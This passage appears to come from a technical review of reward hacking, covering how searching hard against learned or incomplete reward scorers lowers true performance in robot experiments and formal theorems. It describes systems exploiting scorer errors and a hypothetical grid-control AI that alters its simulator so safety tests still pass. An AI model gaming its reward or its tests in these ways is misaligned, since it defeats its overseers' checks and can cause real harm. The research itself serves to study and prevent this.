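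The evidence is weaker for the running tasks. On the cheetah, the copied policy's average return has a standard error of 114, so hard search may not be worse than that policy, though the drop from gentle to hard search is clear. On the hopper, harder search reduced the return from 575 to 396 even with the perfect scorer. In most runs at a temperature of 1 or below, the hopper fell over before the episode ended, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can't predict this. With the learned scorer, the return fell by 112 points rather than 179, so most or all of that drop could come from the short horizon.

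More labels helped on one task but not on another. With 2,000 simulated labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but cut it on the plate task from 977 to 319. Human labels weren't always worse than simulated ones. On the same 300 plate pairs, hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with simulated ones.

Search raised the return on the window task from 295 to between 375 and 392 for every number of labels. It made no real difference on a button-pressing task.

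The losses also appeared with other kinds of planner and scorer. When the planner used a learned model of the physics, harder search still lowered the return on the cheetah from 377 to 255 and on the drawer from 842 to 650. A scorer that saw only camera images was as accurate on held-out pairs as the original, but when the planner searched hard using it, the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs. In a best-of-n test on single actions, one noisy action scored 755 on the drawer, while the action rated highest of 16 by a scorer trained on 500 pairs scored 530. When the scorer was trained on 2,000 pairs, choosing the highest-rated action beat taking a single noisy action at every sample size.

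### How wrong can the predicted gain be?

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how much of a planner's predicted gain can be due to the scorer's errors. Each of $N$ plans has a true return $J_i$ and a score $\hat J_i$, so the scorer's error on plan $i$ is $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. If the planner gives plan $i$ weight $p_i$, then $w_i = Np_i$ is that weight relative to equal weighting, where every $w_i$ is 1.

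The true gain from search, $\Delta$, is the weighted average of the true returns minus their plain average, and the predicted gain, $\hat\Delta$, is the same for the scores. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,e_i = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error. The second step works because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, so an error shared by all the plans has no effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. This gives their Lemma 1:

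$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the error spread, the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the plans, and $s$ measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. If the planner weights the best half of the plans equally and drops the rest, $s$ is 1. If it keeps only the best tenth, $s$ is 3, and if it keeps only the best of 256 plans, $s$ is about 16.

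No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the planner picks one plan out of four, and the scorer overrates that plan by 3 and underrates the others by 1 each. The predicted gain is 3 too high. The error spread and the distance are both $\sqrt3$, so their product, the bound, is also 3.

### When search can guarantee a gain

If the error spread is known only to be at most $\sigma$, the planner's guaranteed gain is $\hat\Delta - \sigma s$. For example, suppose 256 plans have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.2.

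| Plans the planner averages | Predicted gain | Distance $s$ | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Best tenth | 1.7 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Single best | 2.8 | 16 | 3.2 | −0.4 |

Choosing the top-scoring plan gives the highest predicted gain but doesn't guarantee any real gain. Sampling more plans makes this worse, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of plans while the top score barely rises. This is a worst case, and with independent random errors the optimizer's curse would typically inflate the top score much less.

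Theorem 1 determines when a gain can be guaranteed. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also applies to the scores, so the predicted gain is at most $\hat\sigma s$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. If the error spread is at least $\hat\sigma$, errors could account for all the differences between the scores, so no weighting can guarantee a gain and the safest choice is not to search.

If the error spread is smaller than $\hat\sigma$, some weightings do guarantee a gain, and the best of them is

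$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ chosen so that } \lambda s = \sigma$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the weights average 1. These are called $\chi^2$ weights, after the measure of distance $s^2$. They rise in a straight line above the cutoff, whereas exponential weights rise ever more steeply. The condition $\lambda s = \sigma$ marks the point where searching slightly harder stops paying. With $\chi^2$ weights, a small extra distance adds $\lambda s$ per unit to the predicted gain and $\sigma$ per unit to the largest possible error.

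The scorer's units are arbitrary, so Bakshi and Bose restate the condition using $\rho$, the correlation between scores and true returns across the planner's proposals. The theorem can certify a gain only if $\rho$ is positive, and even then it guarantees the direction of the gain but not its size.

A check of the theorem at 2,042 states used the true error spread, which a real planner wouldn't know. The optimal rule didn't lose at any state and gained 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations on average. Standard hard search had a higher average gain in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations. A robot makes a decision at every step, so it has many chances to reach a bad state.

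The theorem doesn't account for the planner executing an average of plans, which can be worse than any of them. If one plan goes left around an obstacle and another goes right, their average may hit it. The loss from averaging was small in the tests, at most 0.15 standard deviations. More importantly, the theorem covers only the 20 steps the planner looks ahead. On the plate task with simulated labels, the planner's choices were better than average over those 20 steps, and the loss came from what happened afterwards.

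### Why the accuracy test gives no warning

The drawer scorer trained on 500 simulated labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals. If scores and returns are both normally distributed, it would order about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly, barely better than chance. The correlation between the hopper scorer's reward for each step and the true reward was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

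One test uses held-out pairs from the same recordings as the training pairs. For the arm, these pairs include both good runs and very clumsy ones. The other test uses pairs of the planner's proposals, which all start from the same state and differ only by noise, so they are much harder to tell apart.

The correlation on the proposals also predicts how the return changes as search begins. While no weight has reached zero, the true gain with $\chi^2$ weights is $\rho\,\sigma_J\,s$, where $\sigma_J$ is the spread of the true returns. For small moves, $s$ is about $\sqrt2$ times $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from equal weights, so

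$$\Delta \approx \sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_J\,d$$

The same is true of exponential weights, and the predicted slope was within 6% of the measured slope in eleven of thirteen settings. Across all search strengths, the return on each task roughly followed $ad - bd^2$, the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n with language models. Return rose and then fell on the two running tasks, fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout on the window task.

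Search also has to make up for the return lost by adding noise to the proposals. On most tasks, adding noise to the copied policy's plan lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selecting better plans with the learned scorers recovered only part of that loss. On the window task, noise lowered return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, which explains why search helped there.

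### The 55 pairs that looked alike

The scorer trained on one person's 300 drawer labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, but planning with it gave the worst results. Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 pairs that the person had called ties.

The researchers trained new scorers on the same 300 pairs. When they put every pair in its true order, including the 55 the person had judged as ties, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 pairs at random gave the same result, so having fewer pairs wasn't the problem. When they left out the 55 ties instead and kept the other pairs in their true order, the drawer never opened, so mistakes in the person's other choices can't explain the failure either. The scorer needed to learn the order of the close pairs, which the person couldn't see.

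Each of these results comes from ten runs, but they are consistent with what the planner has to do. The recordings show the arm pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle. On video, that can look much like a successful pull, and if the scorer rates the two the same, the planner gets no higher score for reaching the handle. When the two researchers later compared pairs of the planner's proposals, they called about 70% of the pairs ties.

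Larger robot reward models also have trouble with fine distinctions. *Position* (2026), which argues that such models need more examples of bad behaviour, tested three of them against human rankings. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% on tool-use tasks.

### Comparing the fixes

Bakshi and Bose tested several ways to limit the damage. For the cautious ensemble, they trained five scorers on the same labels and used the average score minus one standard deviation, which penalises plans whose five scores vary widely. Other fixes use $\chi^2$ weights or set the temperature automatically.

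| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| $\chi^2$ weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| $\chi^2$ weights on the average of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
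| Calibration on 100 pairs of proposals | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer task with simulated labels. There, hard search moved the arm into a corner that the training data never covered, and the five scorers gave it different scores. The ensemble helped little on the drawer task with human labels or on the plate task, probably because the scorers made the same mistakes. Across the experiments, the spread of their scores underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

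$\chi^2$ weights made little difference on the arm tasks. They gave about the same return as exponential weights when both were equally far from equal weights, so they help mainly by staying closer to equal weights.

Calibration estimates the scorer's error on the planner's own proposals. A person, or an oracle that knows the true returns, ranks 100 pairs of proposals. If the scorer agrees on a share $c$ of them, the planner estimates the correlation and the error spread as

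$$\hat\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\right), \qquad \sigma = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$$

It then uses the $\chi^2$ weights from Theorem 1. If the scorer agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, $\hat\rho$ is 0.71 and the error spread is 71% of the spread of the scores. If the scorer agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner doesn't search. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and returns.

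Calibration with an oracle was the safest fix. The arm succeeded in every run, and with simulated labels it kept 94% of the copied policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate. But it scored slightly lower than uniform averaging on both tasks, so search still lowered the return. With human labels the calibrated planner never searched, so its return equals that of uniform averaging. Running the copied policy without the planner would have done better on all the arm tasks in the table. Calibration did beat the copied policy on the hopper, but on the window task it was too conservative to get the full gain from search.

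A real robot has no oracle, so Bakshi and Bose also calibrated the drawer scorer with their own rankings of the 100 pairs. When the rankings came from the person whose labels had trained the scorer, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Part of the problem was that people tend to mark the harder pairs as ties, so the scorer's agreement with them on the remaining pairs overstates its accuracy. Correcting for the share of ties raised success with the first person's rankings to 10 of 10 runs.

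The correction can't detect a mistake that the scorer has learned from the person who checks its scores. If that person prefers movements that only look like a firm pull, the scorer will learn to rate those movements highly, and the person's rankings will agree with its scores. Random ranking mistakes are less dangerous, because they lower the agreement and make the planner more cautious.

### Labelling what the planner does

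Labelling the planner's own behaviour was the fix that helped most. On the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 simulated labels, ran the planner with it, and used 250 more labels on the resulting episodes. With the same total of 500 labels, this raised hard search's score from 504 to 834. With the cautious ensemble, the planner scored 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs. This beat the copied policy's 898 and matched the result with 2,000 ordinary labels.

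Gao and colleagues had predicted such a gain for language models but had not tested it. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on the springs and masses. In each round, the current planner and an earlier controller start from the same state, a person picks the better result, and the scorer retrains on all the choices so far. This method took fewer comparisons than choosing pairs at random.

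Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, describe a planner that gets a bonus for visiting states where its scorer is uncertain, because new labels would be most informative there. Bakshi and Bose tested a planner based on this idea without giving it new labels, and it scored 68 on the plate with no successes. The result was still bad without the bonus, so the strength of the search was probably the cause. The test is weak evidence about UBP2 as Nabail and colleagues use it, since they plan this way only while new labels are still coming in.

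### Other robots and other scorers

Bakshi and Bose ran all their experiments in simulation with small scorers. Most averages come from ten runs, with five versions of the scorer and two starting positions. The human labels covered two tasks and came from only two people, who were also running the study. The evidence that labelling the planner's own behaviour works comes from a single task with simulated labels.

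Two other studies tested much larger models. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer scored a successful run above a failed one 85% of the time, but above a run that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Training raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11. A physical robot arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before this training and 24% after it.

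The same check worked for Luo and colleagues, who studied trained policies rather than planners. They ran the policy a few hundred times before training and compared the scores of its wrong-object runs with the scores of the runs that training could replace. This correctly predicted whether training would make the mistake more common in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance.

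In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less harm from search. They had a large model suggest robot actions from camera images and instructions, then chose among the suggestions using a scorer that they had deliberately given wrong physics or object positions. Across 60 simulated tasks, choosing from 75 suggestions instead of taking one raised the rate of safe success from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect scorer.

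The difference was larger for safety. With the perfect scorer, the share of runs that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3% to 4.5%, but with the faulty scorers it fell only to 9.1%. When Khattar and colleagues allowed only actions that the scorer predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe actions chosen still rose from 95 with 5 suggestions to 161 with 75. Some of that rise may come from difficult states that they left out of the 5-suggestion count because none of the suggestions looked safe. Soft best-of-n, which doesn't always take the top-scoring suggestion, raised safe success from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of physics error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another. It made little difference when the object positions were wrong.

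## When maximising a proxy harms the goal

In the experiments so far, searching harder sometimes raised the true score and sometimes lowered it. Several theorems describe when a proxy is safe to maximise. They apply to both gaps in the first section, because the proxy can be a planner's internal reward replacing the evaluation reward, or the evaluation reward replacing the intended goal. Here "true reward" means whichever measure the proxy replaces.

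Most of this work starts from Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and the delivery robot can illustrate each:

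- regressional: the proxy is the goal plus random noise, which leads to the optimizer's curse. The route with the highest parcel forecast will on average deliver fewer than forecast.
- extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. In the robot's records, which stop at 15 km/h, faster runs delivered more parcels. The planner picks 40 km/h and the parcels fall off.
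- causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. The robot's lid opens at every delivery, so counting openings works until the planner starts opening the lid for its own sake.
- adversarial: somebody with other goals takes advantage of the proxy. The planner avoids streets with reported traffic jams, so residents who want a quiet street report jams that don't exist.

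Regressional failure is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it probably the easiest kind to overcome, because the Bayesian correction deals with it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

Causal failure doesn't need extreme values, since the first unnecessary opening of the lid already earns a reward without serving the goal. Gao and colleagues give an example with language models in which informative answers are both better and longer. A scorer may then learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial failures in their experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. They warn that their fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

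### Is any proxy completely safe?

A completely safe proxy would be one that can never rise while the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

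Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It sometimes gives equal scores to plans of different value, but it never reverses their order.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

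Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. They prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

A geometric picture shows why. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its return is the sum of each coordinate times the reward for that action in that state. A reward therefore defines a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The points for all randomised policies fill a solid region.

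Suppose the proxy's direction is (1, 0) and the true reward's is (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees apart. A step of (0.2, −0.6) from a point inside the region raises the proxy by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 0.2. Such a step exists for any two different directions, and it stays inside the region if it is short enough. Potential-based bonuses are an exception because they change the reward only in directions where the region has no width.

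Restricting the set of policies helps only if the remaining set contains no solid region, however small. Keeping only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, isn't enough, because both sets still contain one. A finite set of policies has no such region because its points are isolated. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies, some other reward is unhackable with respect to the first and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually rotates the reward until two policies tie, then stops before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the proof works only if the points don't all lie on one line. If they do, all the policies tie at once and the new reward is constant.

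These results rule out an unconditional guarantee, but they don't show how often harm occurs. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable pair of rewards is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition of hackability counts any disagreement between the rewards, even over a policy that no search would find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a way to do that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a useful one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

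*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for planners with the right reward but the wrong model of the world. Over the same large sets of policies, the model and reality rank some pair in opposite orders unless they agree on every pair or one of them makes all policies equal. This is true however accurate the model is, but accuracy limits the size of the disagreement. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. No two policies can differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in one order under the model and by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other order in reality, provided that

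$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, this limits such reversals to about 0.1 out of a maximum return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, and to about 10 out of 100 at 0.99. The result fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a planner with a poor model should use a shorter horizon.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

A disagreement between two rewards matters only if the search reaches a point where they disagree. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same picture to trace a search. In a finite problem, the policies form a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A search that always follows the steepest increase in the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then slides along it.

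If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward must rise along the straight part of the search, but it may fall after the turn. Suppose a delivery robot's policies differ only in the share of parcels delivered, $x$, and driving speed, $y$. The limits are 1 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. The proxy is $x + 0.5y$, but the true reward is $x - 0.5y$ because fast driving is dangerous. Starting from $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, the search raises both rewards until it reaches $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, where the proxy is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.75. There are no more parcels to deliver, so only driving faster can raise the proxy. At $y = 2$, the proxy is 2 and the true reward has fallen back to 0.

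The path may meet several faces, and the true reward could start falling at each turn. A smaller angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely. If the designer can put a limit on this angle, they can use the same geometry to find a safe point to stop searching.

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, random decision problems and tree-shaped problems. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the strongest level of optimisation earned less true reward than some weaker level. That percentage depends on how they generated the problems, so it doesn't predict how often hand-written or learned rewards will fail. But the experiments show that a hackable proxy can often be maximised without that loss.

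### Leaving out something that competes for resources

Designers don't usually blend their rewards with random ones, but they do leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this can cause unlimited harm under the following premises:

1. People care about several features of the world, and more of each is better.
2. The features compete for limited resources, so reducing one makes room for more of another.
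3. The proxy rewards only some of the features.
4. The planner keeps going until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.
5. Trade-offs eventually become bad ones. Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or makes people worse off overall.

A planner that maximises the proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. This happens because, as long as some of that feature is left, the planner can trade it for a little more of what the proxy rewards.

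For a two-feature example, suppose a video site's value is its advertising revenue $a$ plus its users' well-being $w$, and the proxy is revenue alone. Because users' attention is limited, $w$ can be at most $10 - a^2/10$.

| Revenue (proxy) | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

At first the proxy helps, because each unit of revenue reduces well-being by less than one unit. Beyond 5 units of revenue, each further unit reduces well-being by more than one unit, and beyond 10 the site is worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a similar example with four features and a proxy that covers two of them. Whichever two they chose, the total value eventually fell below its starting point.

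The theorem depends heavily on the second premise. A planner gains nothing by reducing a feature that doesn't compete with the ones it maximises, although it may still damage that feature by accident. The amount of harm also depends on how far the omitted feature can fall. If a law kept well-being at 7.5 or more, the planner in the example would stop at the best possible point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small increases in an incomplete proxy raise total value if the proxy covers the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources and the planner doesn't waste the resources it frees up. In the example, the proxy should reward revenue up to 5 units and well-being after that. They conclude that people should keep revising the proxy as the world changes. In their model, this guarantees improvement only if the planner changes the world slowly compared with how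 often people revise the proxy.

### Small average errors and very large rare ones

A learned scorer may cover every feature and still be badly wrong about some plans, even if its average error on its training data is very low.

Suppose a scorer of delivery plans is exactly right about every recorded plan except those that throw the parcels over a fence, which make up one plan in 10,000. Those plans are worth 0, but the scorer gives them 10, so its average error on the records is only 0.001. If the best plan is worth 6, a planner that searches all the plans for the one with the highest score will throw the parcels over the fence and get 0 instead of 6.

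An accurate enough scorer would prevent this. Suppose every possible plan makes up at least a share $p$ of the training data and the average error is $\epsilon$. Then the errors on the chosen plan and the best plan add up to at most $\epsilon/p$, which is also the most the planner can lose. But if $p$ is one in 10,000, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001. If some plans never occur in the data, this guarantee no longer holds.

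*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies whose rare errors can be arbitrarily large. The proxy is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

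Developers often limit how far training can move a language model from its reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this may fail if the proxy is heavy-tailed. However small the limit and however high the target for average proxy reward, some policy within the limit reaches the target by very occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the original policy, and a new policy scores above a million on one answer in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the original distribution were light-tailed, with a chance of $e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

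If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the proxy can rise without limit while the true reward stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, although the theorem shows only that optimisation may fail to raise the true reward, not that it lowers it. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. They think training with an ordinary penalty on divergence would more likely raise both the proxy and the divergence, which could allow the true reward to rise too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed cap on divergence.

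Their other theorems are closer to how a planner works. Suppose it picks at random among all plans that score above some threshold, and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the chosen plans' average true reward eventually falls back to that of an unselected plan, because the top scores come almost entirely from huge errors. If the error has a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a stronger effect for errors that follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, where a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

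Whether this matters depends on the errors real scorers make. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Producing their best example in 1% of responses would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, so larger errors may exist.

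Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a proxy safe, because the errors can depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exact for plans worth less than −1 or more than 1, and makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on those in between. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but nearly all extremely high scores come from errors on the middle group, so strong selection usually returns a mediocre plan. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

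### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify in an objective for a very capable system to maximise it safely. They consider objectives that reward only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the system learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

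They compare the result with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward from giving a fully capable system an objective that has nothing to do with the goal. They expect this value to be much lower, because the system would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. They define a catastrophe as an average result below a chosen threshold between the two values.

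To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{att}}\; D_{KL}\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, and $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. $\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin flip that lands heads with probability $q$. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring it about if it tried. The attainability $p_{att}$ is the highest of these probabilities.

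The KL term reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/p_{att}$ accounts for the possibility that this outcome is unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs a list of about a million safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that one is available.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a feasible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a system that writes and runs software, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and nobody has estimated the quantities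 that determine how much the theorem matters in practice.

In this model, more capable systems are more dangerous. Marklund and colleagues describe a system that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. A weak system could hardly get a change accepted, but a very capable one could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would risk a huge blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks, but there may be too many others to list.

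They also prove a result in the other direction, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and moderate search strength does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the right proxy or search strength.

The most doubtful assumption behind the lower bound is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad tells you nothing about similar ones. Real preferences are far more structured. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes in known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward. They argue that this needn't reduce the information required by much, because if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, a whole group is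 no easier to attain than a single outcome. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes possible, which may not be true of people, whose preferences developed in the world they live in.

The designer in this model cannot correct the proxy once the system starts learning about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that continual feedback would reduce how much the designer must specify in advance. They claim that their results cover any objective that current AI development produces, but the theorem applies only to a system that maximises that objective. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising its training objective, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when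 it would be safe.

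## Planning cautiously when the reward may be wrong

Several methods give the planner a definite rule for planning cautiously, whereas Goldilocks' Law doesn't determine how hard it should search. Each method has a guarantee about the true reward, which holds only if the designer can supply a trustworthy starting point, such as a record of harmless behaviour.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward leaves it out. A robot that later meets lava and takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. The problem here is the designer's limited foresight, whereas Sorg and colleagues changed the reward because the planner was limited.

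The remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, by the designer's real standards, in the environment the designer had in mind. Let each reward be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights, $w^*$ the intended ones and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals that $\tilde w$ leads to in the design environment $\tilde M$, then

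$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}, \qquad P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The parameter $\beta$ is how good we assume the designer is at writing rewards. The right-hand formula is Bayes' rule, where $P(w)$ is the prior probability of the weights. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that weights don't seem likely just because they give all behaviour a high value.

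For example, suppose Alice can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the lawn. If she cares about the grass, the path is worth 2 more to her. If she doesn't, the lawn is worth 1 more because it is shorter. With $\beta = 1$, she writes the path reward 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing the path reward raises the probability that she cares about the grass from 50% to 77%.

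The design environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z$. Every possible lava weight therefore remains as probable as it was before.

Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either approximate it with a sample of rewards or treat the behaviour $\tilde\phi$ as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

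### Taking the worst case

A planner that maximises the average reward plans as if the average weights were the true ones, so uncertainty about the weights doesn't make it cautious. Suppose a dirt step scores −1 and the lava weight is −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. The direct route has four dirt steps and one lava step, and the detour has nine dirt steps. On average the direct route scores −4 and the detour −9, so the robot crosses the lava.

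Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_i$ and choose the route whose worst score is highest. The direct route could score −14, so the robot goes round. They tried two versions of this rule:

$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i\, w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

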